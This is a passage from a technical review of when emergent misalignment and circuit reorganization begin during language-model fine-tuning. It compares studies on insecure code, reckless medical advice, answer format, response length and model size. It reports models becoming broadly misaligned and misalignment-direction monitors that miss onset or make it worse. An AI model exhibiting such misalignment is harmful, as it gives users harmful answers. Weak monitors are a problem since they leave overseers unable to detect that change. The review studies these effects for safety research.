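| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 200 | 2.06 | 28 | 3,584 | 87.2% | 32 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 200 | 1.00 | 32 | 4,096 | 100.0% | No significant loss |

The safe steps differ by a factor of 4.5, so neither a step count nor an example count transfers between these models. Progress on the code task looks more consistent across models, since every model had learned at least 75% of the task before misalignment became detectable. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment comes from continuing to train after the task is nearly learned. But measured progress cannot increase once the task is fully learned. DeepSeek-V3.1 under seed 200 had reached 100% by step 8 and Qwen3-30B-Base by step 32, so a rule based on task progress could not have predicted when misalignment would become detectable in either run.

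### Why the dates are hard to compare

Schreiber and Goldstein chose each model's learning rate using what they call established scaling heuristics, but they do not give the values, so readers cannot calculate the summed learning rate at onset. If DeepSeek-V3.1-Base trained at a much lower rate than Qwen3-235B, its later onset could correspond to the same summed learning rate. Learning rate cannot explain all the variation in onset, though, because Qwen3-235B's two runs presumably shared one rate and their safe steps still differed by a factor of two.

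The significance rule can detect smaller gaps in some models than in others, for reasons unrelated to training. The published p-values allow a rough estimate of the smallest gap each test could detect. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a final gap of 2.29 with a p-value of 0.010, which implies a standard error of about 0.89. Only a gap above about 1.7 points would therefore have been significant. The same calculation, using the seed that showed no misalignment, gives a limit of about 1.0 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.5 for Qwen3-30B-Base. A gap of 0.8 would have ended the safe period in Qwen3-30B-Base but not in the other two. The noise may be uneven because the analysis excluded completions that consisted of code, possibly leaving some models with fewer scores.

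These limits alone can produce different onset steps. If the gap in each model grew steadily from the first step to its final value at step 43, it would become significant at about step 21 in Llama-3.1-70B, step 22 in Qwen3-30B-Base and step 33 in DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. The actual safe steps were later, at 28, 32 and 36, but in the same order.

Part of the delay may come from Schreiber and Goldstein's search method, which started at the last checkpoint and worked backwards until it found one without a significant gap. If a model is already misaligned at three late checkpoints and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it, the chance that at least one test misses is about 49%. A single miss ends the search and makes that late checkpoint the safe step.

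The best evidence of a real onset is the DeepSeek-V3.1 curve under seed 100, where the gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then rose sharply. Even there, the flat stretch probably covers only one or two checkpoints. The paper gives the checkpoint interval as 5 steps, but every safe step for alignment on insecure code is a multiple of 4, and safe steps of 3 and 31 elsewhere in the paper fit neither interval. If checkpoints were 4 steps apart, the change in DeepSeek-V3.1 became detectable between steps 8 and 12 (1,024 to 1,536 examples).

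The order in which the models degrade also depends on the measure. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base was the last to become misaligned but lost truthfulness almost immediately. Qwen3-235B under seed 200 lost alignment before truthfulness, with safe steps of 12 for alignment and 36 for truthfulness.

A model stopped at a safe step may still have changed internally. Schreiber and Goldstein gave early-stopped copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B system prompts (standing instructions) that encouraged bad behaviour. Under the prompts labelled malicious, evil and insecure, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48% of the time, compared with 52 to 53% for the fully trained copy and 21 to 27% for the copy trained on secure code. Most of the change in this model had apparently happened before the safe step, although ordinary prompts did not reveal it. In contrast, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1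 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time under the evil prompt, much closer to the secure copy (36%) than to the fully trained one (74%).

### GPT-4o at a lower learning rate

GPT-4o has no measured onset because OpenAI's fine-tuning service returned only the finished model. Schreiber and Goldstein tried to create their own checkpoints by fine-tuning on one slice of the data after another. Small slices produced no measurable change and larger ones skipped past the transition, so the researchers lowered the learning rate instead.

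Cutting GPT-4o's learning rate to 0.03 times the default, as described earlier, reduced the alignment gap from 2.38 to 0.56 points with little loss on the code task. Under the steady-drift account, the slower run ended where a full-rate run would be after 3% of its steps. None of the misaligned open-model runs is known to have learned the code task that early. GPT-4o's default rate may have been high enough for it to learn the task in a tiny part of the run. Alternatively, the lower rate may have led to a different solution that performs the task with fewer side effects. Results from one reduced rate cannot distinguish between these explanations.

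Souly and colleagues' experiments with planted examples suggest a third reading. If their inverse-square-root scaling also held for GPT-4o, 5,400 examples at 0.03 times the rate would be equivalent to about 935 at the full rate, close to the last safe point of DeepSeek-V3.1. The comparison is rough because the behaviours and models differ.

### The claimed size threshold

Both consistently misaligned open models have more than 200 billion parameters, so Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that a model needs a minimum capacity to develop misalignment reliably. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the alignment gap was 0.67 (p = 0.012).

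Only four of the 13 models have about 200 billion parameters or more, so there is little evidence about the threshold itself. Two of the four are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. GPT-4o's gap is also uncertain. The correlation uses 2.38 points, but the paper elsewhere gives alignment scores of 90.4% and 77.0% for the secure and insecure copies, which would be a gap of only 1.34 on the ten-point scale.

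The cutoff at 200 billion parameters also depends on one borderline test. Llama-3.1-70B had an average gap of 1.53 across its two seeds, larger than Qwen3-235B's 1.12, but it was not classed as consistently misaligned because one seed had a p-value of 0.051. If that value had been 0.049, the smallest consistently misaligned model would have had 70 billion parameters.

Models of the same size also differed. Qwen3-30B-Base became misaligned under one of two seeds, while its instruction-tuned version did so under neither. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct did not become misaligned, and under one seed its insecure copy was significantly better aligned than its secure copy. In the DeepSeek pair, the instruction-tuned model changed more than the base model. Training between pretraining and the experiment therefore seems to matter, but not always in the same direction.

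Even the definition of size is open to question. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). Both have far fewer active parameters than Llama-3.1-70B. Schreiber and Goldstein counted all parameters because all of them may affect what the model learns. They also acknowledge that the correlation may depend on the two largest effects or reflect differences between model families.

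The paper's second experiment considerably weakens the idea of a minimum size. All 12 models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice became misaligned, including Qwen3-4B. Larger models were still affected more, with a correlation of 0.90, but they did not become misaligned earlier. The last safe step was 3 for both the 4-billion-parameter Qwen and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1, and between 1 and 4 for every other model except DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which had no safe checkpoint. At these safe steps, the training loss had completed between 4% and 72% of its eventual fall, so the pattern of learning the task first and becoming misaligned later did not hold either.

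Some of this may be the trained behaviour rather than a broader change, because the test sentences are about harm and human safety, which bad medical advice directly involves. Still, the two experiments suggest that model size affects the severity of misalignment more than its onset.

### Misalignment in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found strong misalignment in models far below the supposed threshold. They wrote harmful answers to four kinds of request (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization) in each of three fields (medicine, finance and sport). They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each of the 12 combinations and tested every copy on all 12. Their set-up differed from Schreiber and Goldstein's in almost every respect.

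| | Schreiber and Goldstein | Askin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5,400 examples of insecure code | 4,100 harmful answers of one kind |
| Batch size and steps | 128, 43 steps | 16, about 256 steps |
| LoRA | Rank 32, α 64 | Rank 32, α 64, rank-stabilized |
| Learning rate | Set per model, values not given | 0.0001, decaying linearly after 5 warm-up steps |
| Counted as misaligned | Significant gap from a copy trained on secure code | Answers scoring below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, out of 100 |

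After fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave misaligned answers 52.1% of the time on average, compared with 49.8% for Qwen3-14B and 46.5% for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. These averages include tests on the same kind of prompt as the training data, so they overstate how far the misalignment spread. Still, the change was large. On four of the combinations, the original Llama model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for copies fine-tuned on one of those four.

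Schreiber and Goldstein had tested the same Llama model. When trained on insecure code, it showed no significant misalignment with either seed, but when trained on reckless medical advice, its last safe step was 2. The two studies therefore agree where their data are similar. Whether an 8-billion-parameter model becomes misaligned depends heavily on its training data. The form of the answers may matter too, as it did in Rao and colleagues' length-matched comparison.

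The amount of training is another possible cause. Askin and colleagues trained for six times as many steps, and rank-stabilized LoRA divides α by the square root of the rank rather than by the rank. With α at 64 and a rank of 32, this raises the scaling factor from 2 to 11.3, so the initial change to the weights is about 5.7 times as large at the same learning rate. Without Schreiber and Goldstein's learning rates, we can't tell how much more training the smaller models received overall.

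Askin and colleagues evaluated these runs only at the end, so they don't report when onset occurred. In their one experiment with measurements over time, they trained a fresh "student" model from a misaligned "teacher". The student saw only harmless-looking answers but still picked up the teacher's misalignment. They compared three ways of training the student and measured Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after each of three epochs.

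| How the student learned | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's answers | 31.9% | 33.0% | 33.5% |
| Writing its own answers, which the teacher scored | 34.8% | 40.8% | 42.2% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token | 40.2% | 43.0% | 43.5% |

The misalignment levelled off within two or three epochs, both here and in Qwen3-14B, but this gives little information about when it began. After one epoch, which was at most 150 steps, the Llama students had already reached between 82% and 95% of their final level, so the onset came before this first measurement.

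The final level was also largely the same for learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0003. Runs with very different onsets could therefore end at similar levels, which is a good reason not to use finished models to infer when a change occurred.

### Why models might differ at equal settings

Two models fine-tuned with the same data, steps and learning rate would still have different starting points, including what they already do well. Askin and colleagues tested this on a transformer the size of GPT-2 small, which they trained from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two valid answers, one of which they labelled aligned. They first taught the model to give the aligned answer on every task in every domain (a set of sequences with its own patterns). They then fine-tuned it for ten steps to give the other answer on one task in one domain, and measured how far the switch spread to the same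 task in other domains.

The switch spread further on tasks the aligned model had performed more accurately. This trend weakened when the spread was divided by the change in the training domain, so some of it came from easier tasks being easier to switch in the first place. The spread also depended on pretraining. Among copies pretrained with different proportions of the misaligned answer, the rate of that answer outside the training cell rose on the hardest task from about 7% to 15% as the proportion increased from 32.5% to 100%. On the easiest task, the rate stayed between 15% and 18%.

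The copies had the same architecture and settings, so the difference in outcome came from their histories alone. This is evidence about how widely a change spreads, not when it begins, and the comparison of accuracy across tasks covers only six. It does suggest that size could matter indirectly, since larger models usually perform more tasks well and a change might therefore spread further in them.

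Initial alignment is a less useful predictor. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned lost more alignment during training on insecure code (r = −0.60). But initial alignment did not predict the gap from the secure copy (r = −0.15), which suggests that such models are more sensitive to fine-tuning in general.

Width, the number of values each layer passes to the next, could also matter. Suppose a unit sums 1,000 inputs of size 1. If an Adam step with clear gradients shifts every weight by the learning rate, 0.0001, in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by 0.1. With 4,000 inputs, it rises by 0.4, so a wider model can change faster under full fine-tuning at the same learning rate. LoRA weakens this effect early in training because the matrix that starts at zero has only as many inputs as the rank, which is 32 in these studies, regardless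 of the model's width. A step threshold from full fine-tuning might therefore vary more with width than one from LoRA.

The length of pretraining matters too. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The model improved steadily during pretraining. But after instruction tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, even with the learning rate tuned separately for each.

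These checkpoints came from a single pretraining run with a falling learning rate, so Springer and colleagues repeated the test under better control. They trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then fine-tuned each model at fixed learning rates and measured its perplexity on general web text, where lower perplexity means better prediction. At any given rate, fine-tuning did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights also did more damage to these models.

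They explain this with a simple two-layer linear network that learns features of its data one at a time, strongest first. With random noise of size γ on each weight, learning a new feature of strength σ changes the loss by roughly

(2dγ² − σ) · σ

where d is the width. The feature lowers the loss by σ² but gives the noise another place to do damage, which costs 2dγ²σ. With a width of 100 and γ of 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 still helps, while learning one of strength 0.2 makes the noisy network worse. At a width of 400, the break-even strength rises to 2. In this toy model, then, wider networks are more vulnerable to noise of the same size per weight.

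If fine-tuning works similarly, a model with longer pretraining would reach a fixed criterion for damage at a lower summed learning rate. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo models did not show the decline up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2,500 tokens per parameter. If the decline depends on this ratio, the 7-billion-parameter models would need about 17 trillion tokens to show it, which nobody has tested. Developers often train small models on many more tokens per parameter than large ones, so the effect should make small models easier to disturb. Schreiber and Goldstein found the opposite for misalignment, but forgetting general text and becoming broadly misaligned are different outcomes and need not depend on size in the same way.

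### Regular timing in pretraining

The best evidence that onset can be similar across model sizes comes from pretraining and covers both circuits and behaviour. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data with many saved checkpoints. They measured performance on four simple tasks in models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. For models up to 2.8 billion, they also used EAP-IG to extract a circuit at each checkpoint, keeping the smallest one that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

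One task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". Name-mover heads, which copy that name to the end of the sentence, appeared after 2 to 8 billion training tokens in models of different sizes, during or just before the rise in performance. In most models, induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. The ability to complete a range of years with a later year, which depends partly on induction heads, followed immediately.

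"Similar" here covers a fourfold range, from 2 to 8 billion tokens, which is not much narrower than the 4.5-fold range of safe steps among the fine-tuned models. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2.1 billion tokens) apart at this stage, so the range covers only about four of them. The regularity is still impressive, given that the models whose circuits Tigges and colleagues extracted differ fortyfold in size.

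Onset did not reliably come earlier in larger models either. On the name task, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model.

The shared training recipe limits how far these results apply to other models. Every Pythia model used batches of 2.1 million tokens, so tokens and steps describe the timing equally well, and neither measure has been tested at another batch size. The models also trained on the same text. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models may learn skills in order of how often the training data require them. If so, the shared token count would partly reflect the dataset, and a model trained on a different mix of text could form the same circuit much earlier or later. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from one model family whether the pattern is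 general.

For fine-tuning, the Pythia results suggest that model size need not affect onset much when everything else is the same. Large differences between fine-tuned models are therefore more likely to come from their pretraining, their learning rates or the way researchers date onset. Schreiber and Goldstein used the same dating rule for all their models, but the models differed in pretraining and learning rate, and the rule was more sensitive for some models than for others.

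The Pythia dates also mark when a mechanism first forms. Fine-tuning usually starts from a model that already has one, so later changes to existing circuits are a closer comparison. The timing of those changes was much less orderly. In Pythia-160M, one attention head began acting as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped abruptly at 30 billion. Late in training, the main successor head, which finds the next item in a sequence such as numbers or days, also lost its role, just as a head in another layer took it up. Task performance stayed stable throughout. Larger models generally had steadier circuits, but Tigges and colleagues report no common token count at which such replacements happen.

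## Comparing onset across tasks and datasets

A threshold found on one task can transfer to another only if fine-tuning must change the model in similar ways on both. When the pretrained model already performs a task well, it has a circuit for that task, so there may be no reorganization whose onset could be measured. Two studies that found circuit reuse started with tasks their models already performed well, whereas Wang and colleagues found new circuits on arithmetic that their model mostly got wrong before fine-tuning.

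### Tasks the model could already do

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* tested whether models can track objects in boxes. Each prompt lists the object in each of seven boxes and then asks what one box contains, so guessing gives 14% accuracy. Llama-7B answered 66% of 500 prompts correctly. Two copies fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B with LoRA and FLoat-7B with full fine-tuning, reached 82%, and a copy fine-tuned on conversations reached 67%.

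A circuit of 72 attention heads found in Llama-7B still accounts for most of the accuracy of the fine-tuned models Goat-7B and FLoat-7B. With only those heads working and the output of every other head replaced by its average, accuracy was 73% in Goat-7B and 72% in FLoat-7B, or 88 to 89% of what the full models achieved.

The circuit extracted anew from Goat-7B was larger, with 175 heads, 54 of which were in the original circuit. The Jaccard index is only 0.28, so comparing membership alone would probably lead researchers to report a reorganization. But part of the growth came from the researchers' choice to start with 90 heads for Llama-7B and 200 for Goat-7B before removing those that contributed little. The 175 heads also reached 77% in the original Llama-7B, compared with 66% for that model's own circuit, so some of the added heads could apparently help with the task before fine-tuning.

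The improvement came mainly from the heads that fetch the answer. Copying their outputs from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B raised its performance to the fine-tuned model's level. However, the study compared only finished models and left the timing of the improvement to future work.

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, extracted circuits at several points while fine-tuning GPT-2 small on the name-completion task that Tigges and colleagues studied in Pythia. In "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", the right answer is "Rebecca", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues put GPT-2's accuracy on this task at around 98% before any fine-tuning. Chhabra and colleagues therefore used the logit difference, which has no ceiling. It is the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. It started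 at 3.55, which means the model favoured the right name by about 35 to 1.

They trained on 6,360 sentences with a batch size of 10 and a learning rate of 0.00001, so an epoch took 636 steps. The last column below is the share of the circuit's logit difference that came from components outside the original circuit.

| Epochs | Steps | Logit difference | Share from new components |
|---|---|---|---|
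| 0 | 0 | 3.55 | |
| 1 | 636 | 6.32 | 19% |
| 3 | 1,908 | 11.56 | 19% |
| 10 | 6,360 | 15.51 | 10% |
| 15 | 9,540 | 16.77 | 5% |
| 25 | 15,900 | 19.47 | 2% |
| 50 | 31,800 | 22.87 | 2% |
| 100 | 63,600 | 26.83 | 2% |

The logit difference shows no obvious threshold. It rose by about 9 over the first tenfold increase in training and by about 11 over the second. New components mattered most early, then lost importance as the original circuit grew stronger. Under a criterion such as "new components supply at least 15%", onset would fall somewhere in the first 636 steps, but examining only the finished model would reveal almost no change.

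Chhabra and colleagues call this amplification, and most of it fits reuse. The heads that copy the right name and the heads that work against it both had stronger effects. The exception is a small reorganization in a circuit that otherwise stayed the same. A head that normally copies the name only when the main heads fail began copying it all the time, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

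Too little training is unlikely to explain why no larger change occurred. If the learning rate was constant, the summed learning rate was 0.0064 after one epoch and 0.64 after 100. In Wang and colleagues' full fine-tuning on sums up to 100, the circuit changed considerably with a summed learning rate of about 0.0018. The 100-epoch figure is about 350 times larger, though the two are not exactly comparable because the models and extraction methods differ.

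### The same settings with different answers

Chhabra and colleagues also trained GPT-2 small on sentences with only one name changed in each, again using 6,360 examples and the same learning rate and batch size. The results were very different.

When the training sentences ended with the subject's name ("Mark gave flowers to Mark"), the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06 in five epochs. The heads that had copied the correct name now promoted the subject's name, and the heads that had suppressed the correct name now suppressed the subject's. When the sentences ended with a random new name, the copying heads lost their function within three epochs, and the model gave nearly equal scores to several names. When a random name replaced the second mention of the subject ("Tim gave flowers to Rebecca"), the mechanism did not change significantly at any training length tested.

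These runs used the same model and training settings and almost the same number of tokens, but a step count from any one of them would not have predicted the others.

These results also complicate the idea that fine-tuning builds a new circuit when the model starts out weak at the task. The pretrained model favours the right name by 35 to 1, so it would give the subject's name only about 3% of the time. Although it started out very weak at giving the subject's name, most of the change from training it to do so stayed within the heads that already did the task. Retraining on the original sentences then restored the heads' old roles.

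The result was less clear on a second task. GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1713 to the year 17" with a later year. After three epochs of training on earlier years instead, most attention heads had dropped out of the circuit, and the MLP layers that had favoured later years favoured earlier ones. This counts as reorganization because a different set of components now did the task, although Chhabra and colleagues describe the change as localized since no new heads joined.

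### Measuring how well the model starts

A model's starting competence at a task affects both whether and when its circuit changes. If the model gives the right answer a probability of p, the training loss pushes that answer's score up with a strength of 1 − p. At p = 0.98 the push is 0.02, and at p = 0.18 it is 0.82, or 41 times stronger. Under SGD, the weights would therefore start moving much faster on the task the model is worse at. Adam removes most of this difference by rescaling the gradients, but the weaker task may still need a mechanism the model does not have.

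A step threshold from arithmetic therefore gives no reason to expect reorganization at the same step on the name task, where it may not happen at all. Likewise, a long run without reorganization on the name task does not show that arithmetic training can go as long without it.

Raw accuracy is a poor scale for comparing tasks because it compresses differences near 100%. Log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, spread those differences out. The table converts the published accuracies to log odds, except in the last row, where the figure comes from the logit difference.

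| Task | Model | Accuracy before | Log odds before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the indirect object | GPT-2 small | About 98% | 3.9 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | Llama-7B | 66% | 0.7 |
| Multiplication and division | Pythia-1.4B | 39.8% | −0.4 |
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | Pythia-1.4B | 18.3% | −1.5 |
| Number sequences | Pythia-1.4B | 15.7% | −1.7 |
| Naming the subject instead | GPT-2 small | About 3% | −3.6 |

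Averaging the log odds of the right answer over held-out prompts would be better than using accuracy, which scores a near miss the same as a hopeless guess.

Log odds measure how much improvement remains, but not how much of a mechanism already exists. Measuring that requires comparing accuracy with chance. A random guess between two names is right half the time, while a random guess at a sum with hundreds of possible results is right less than 1% of the time, so a model that solves 18% of such sums has clearly learned something about addition. The model in the last row also has a good mechanism, but it gives the opposite answer. A researcher should report both log odds and accuracy relative to chance, and treat two tasks as comparable only if they are close on both.

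A model that scores low on a task can still have some of the parts it needs. Pythia-1.4B solved only 0.9% of two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, although it could do some of the separate steps. Wang and colleagues found that 470 of the 1,000 strongest edges in the two-step circuit were also among the 1,000 strongest in a circuit made by merging the one-step circuits. Such a model may need to connect existing parts, which could take much less training than learning both operations.

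No study has yet cleanly tested whether a model's starting competence determines if fine-tuning reuses or reorganizes its circuits. The studies above differ in model, training data and extraction method as well as in starting competence. Fine-tuning one model on easy and hard versions of the same arithmetic, with the same extraction method, would isolate the effect much better.

### When the format changes but the content does not

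The misalignment studies show that much less important features of the data can also change the result. All 12 open models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study became misaligned after training on medical advice, but few did so reliably after training on insecure code. The datasets differ in form as well as content, since one consists of advice and the other of code, so content may not be the only cause.

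Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, separated the effect of format from that of content by rewriting advice datasets as code and a code dataset as advice. They turned bad medical advice into code functions that return it, and did the same with a dataset of unusual tastes in music and art. They rewrote insecure code as answers to people asking for programming advice. The code versions produced less misalignment than the advice versions in every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average. This figure measures the behaviour of finished models on the eight open-ended questions used in earlier studies.

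The rewriting sometimes changed the content. In Li and colleagues' example of insecure code, the advice version calls a safer pattern "unnecessary fussiness", and the code version has no such remark. That could make the advice version more harmful in its own right. They also do not report matching the two versions' length.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that misalignment spreads mostly to prompts that resemble the training data. In models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, they measured before fine-tuning how far each of 822 chat prompts was from the average training prompt in the model's internal activations. After fine-tuning, the more distant prompts drew less harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models. Averaging the prompts in groups of up to 20 and choosing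 the best layer for each combination both make the correlation look stronger. But the correlation also appeared in many other layers, so the choice of layer did not create it.

If this is right, onset depends on how far the test questions are from the training data. Suppose that in one run misalignment rises evenly over 40 steps, reaching 40% on prompts close to the training data and 10% on distant ones. With a cutoff of 5%, onset comes at step 5 on the close prompts and step 20 on the distant ones. Similarly, if a change of format cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% at every step, a steadily rising rate would take about 2.1 times as many steps to reach any fixed cutoff. Li and colleagues did not measure models during training, so nobody knows whether onset shifts this way.

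Their main comparison also makes it hard to rank datasets, because most models trained on medical advice had three epochs on 5,000 examples, while those trained on insecure code had one epoch on 6,000. Any difference between the datasets could therefore reflect any combination of content, format and amount of training.

### Response length

Rao and colleagues found that most of an apparent rapid recovery from misalignment came from the safe answers being much longer than the risky ones. Answer length also changed how the model responded to a second round of bad data. They used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one written by GPT-4o. They trained the model on one set of answers, then the other, then the first again, for about 700 steps each time. One version used a rank-1 LoRA, which can change the weights in only one direction, and another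 used rank 32. At each tested checkpoint, the model answered eight harmless questions 50 times each, and a second model judged whether the answers were misaligned.

After safe training on the original dataset, the model stayed aligned through a second round of risky advice. When Rao and colleagues made each safe answer about as long as its risky counterpart, the second round misaligned the model again, so the apparent resistance came from the mismatch in answer lengths.

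Equal numbers of examples can provide unequal amounts of training, because each token in an answer contributes to the loss. If safe answers averaged 300 tokens and risky ones 60, then 40 examples of each would provide 12,000 safe tokens and 2,400 risky ones. The safe examples would not necessarily train the model five times as fast, because training usually averages the loss over tokens, so longer answers make the gradient less noisy rather than larger. Under the noisy-Adam account, five times as many independent tokens would speed up useful movement by about √5, or 2.2 times. The real gain is probably smaller, because tokens within an answer are far from independent.

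Length can also act indirectly. A model trained on long, careful answers learns to write similar ones, which a judge may rate as better aligned whatever else has changed. Rao and colleagues did not separate this effect from that of the number of tokens.

### Internal signs that did not mark the onset

If an internal signal always accompanied the onset, researchers could compare tasks without a shared behavioural test. Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, reported that the direction of a small LoRA's weights changed sharply as misalignment began. Rao and colleagues later looked for the same signal.

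One measure of how sharply the weights change direction during training compares their change over the five steps before each checkpoint with their change over the next five. It is −1 if the weights keep moving in a straight line and +1 if they turn back completely. In the first phase of rank-1 training, the measure spiked at about step 200 without a corresponding jump in misalignment. In the later phases, it had many peaks and troughs whether the model was becoming better or worse aligned.

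The comparison is imperfect because it sets the rank-1 weight curve against misalignment scores from the rank-32 runs. The weight pattern was reportedly similar at both ranks, so the mismatch is probably real, but taking both curves from a single run would have been more convincing.

Gradient norms, which measure how strongly each batch pushes on the weights, were no better at showing when behaviour changed. They also spiked near step 200, but Rao and colleagues consider that spike spurious. The norms did distinguish the type of data, as they were lower during training on safe answers than on risky ones.

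Li and colleagues found a related problem with the "misalignment direction", which researchers extract by comparing a model's activations on aligned and misaligned answers. Earlier work suggested that different datasets produce nearly the same direction, and this held for datasets with similar formats. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical, 0 means unrelated), but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the same medical advice written as advice and as code gave directions with a similarity of only 0.46.

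They then tried to remove misalignment from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Removing the direction derived from that model lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction derived from insecure code raised it to 15.28%. A monitor built on one dataset could therefore miss the onset on another, or even move the wrong way. None of these signals is a measure of circuits, so a circuit measure might still work better. It would have to pass the same test on more than one dataset.

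### A procedure for comparing two tasks

A fair comparison of onset between two tasks needs the following steps.

1. Measure starting competence on held-out prompts for both tasks, as log odds and relative to chance. Adjust the difficulty until they match. Arithmetic makes this fairly easy, because larger numbers lower the starting accuracy.
2. Give both tasks the same number of answer tokens, in total and per update, with the same learning rate and schedule.
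3. Match response lengths example by example where possible. Equal averages can hide very different spreads.
4. Date onset with the same measure and criterion on both tasks.

The table shows how far the studies in this section meet these conditions.

| Comparison | Starting competence | Tokens | Response length | Onset dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*: arithmetic or conversations | Matched (same model and test) | Not matched | Not matched | No |
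| Chhabra and colleagues: original or altered names | Not matched (about 98% and 3% for the subject's name) | Nearly matched | Nearly matched | No |
| Wang and colleagues: sequences or least common multiples | Nearly matched (15.7% and 18.8%) | Not matched (500 and 125 steps) | Similar, all short numbers | No |
| Li and colleagues: advice or code | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | No |
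| Rao and colleagues: risky or safe answers | Not matched (each phase starts where the last one ended) | Nearly matched after correction | Matched after correction | Recovery only, in behaviour |

Chhabra and colleagues' design would need the least work to fill the gap. It already holds the training settings and sentence length nearly constant, so it only needs tasks with similar starting odds and checkpoints saved within the first 636 steps.

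## Designing a sweep that could establish a transferable rule

To establish a rule for when circuit reorganization begins, researchers would need a sweep of training runs that varies the learning rate, batch size, schedule and dataset size separately. They would need to identify the onset in every run, then predict it for held-out models and tasks. A sweep on the simpler question of which learning rate to use is a good template.

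### A learning rate that transferred

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) looked for a rule that picks a good learning rate without a new search for every model. They work at Baseten, which sells training services, and their four datasets come from its customers. They fine-tuned nine dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Six were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and three were Llama models with 1 to 8 billion.

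Each run made one pass over 5,000 examples with a cosine learning-rate schedule. The LoRA runs (rank 64, α 32) used five learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.003 and four batch sizes from 8 to 64. The full fine-tuning runs used four learning rates and two batch sizes. Of the 1,008 planned runs, 970 ended with a lower loss on unseen examples than the pretrained model and were kept. All 38 discarded runs used LoRA at the highest learning rate.

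For each family, they fitted a formula that predicts the best learning rate from the model's width, then tested it on the other family. The best LoRA rate was about 0.001 at every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the effect of width was indistinguishable from zero. Full fine-tuning did best at about 0.00003, roughly 33 times lower. When a formula was used on the other family, the loss was at most 0.004 nats higher than with that family's own formula, which means about 0.4% less probability on the right token. The rule also worked for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that they had left out of the fit, where 0.001 was the best LoRA rate in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and batch size.

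This shows that a learning rate can transfer, but not that an onset can. Loss hardly changes near the best rate, so a prediction can be well off and barely raise the loss. When O'Neill and colleagues predicted the best rate for a dataset left out of the fit, about one prediction in ten was wrong by a factor of three or more. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* counted best rates as matching if they were within a factor of two. A developer who plans to stop training just before onset could not tolerate errors that large.

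Batch size had only a weak effect on the best learning rate, which rose by about 17% per doubling of the batch in the smaller Qwen models and not at all in the Llama models. Every run covered the same 5,000 examples, so doubling the batch halved the number of steps. If the best rate were the one that reached a fixed summed learning rate, it would have doubled each time the batch did, and under the noisy-Adam account it would have risen by 41%. The weak effect therefore doesn't support steady drift, in which batch size doesn't affect onset. The best rate seems to depend on something other than the amount of training, perhaps on the point where training becomes unstable.

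O'Neill and colleagues also compared cosine and constant schedules for Qwen3-8B with LoRA, on two datasets and three batch sizes. The constant schedule did better in all six comparisons at a learning rate of 0.0001, but the cosine schedule did better in all six at 0.001. At 0.003, the constant runs ended 1.7 to 5.0 nats above their best checkpoints. A cosine schedule that falls to zero has about half the summed learning rate of a constant one with the same peak, so the constant schedule probably won at the low rate by providing more training. Either schedule can therefore look better when the two are compared at only one learning rate.

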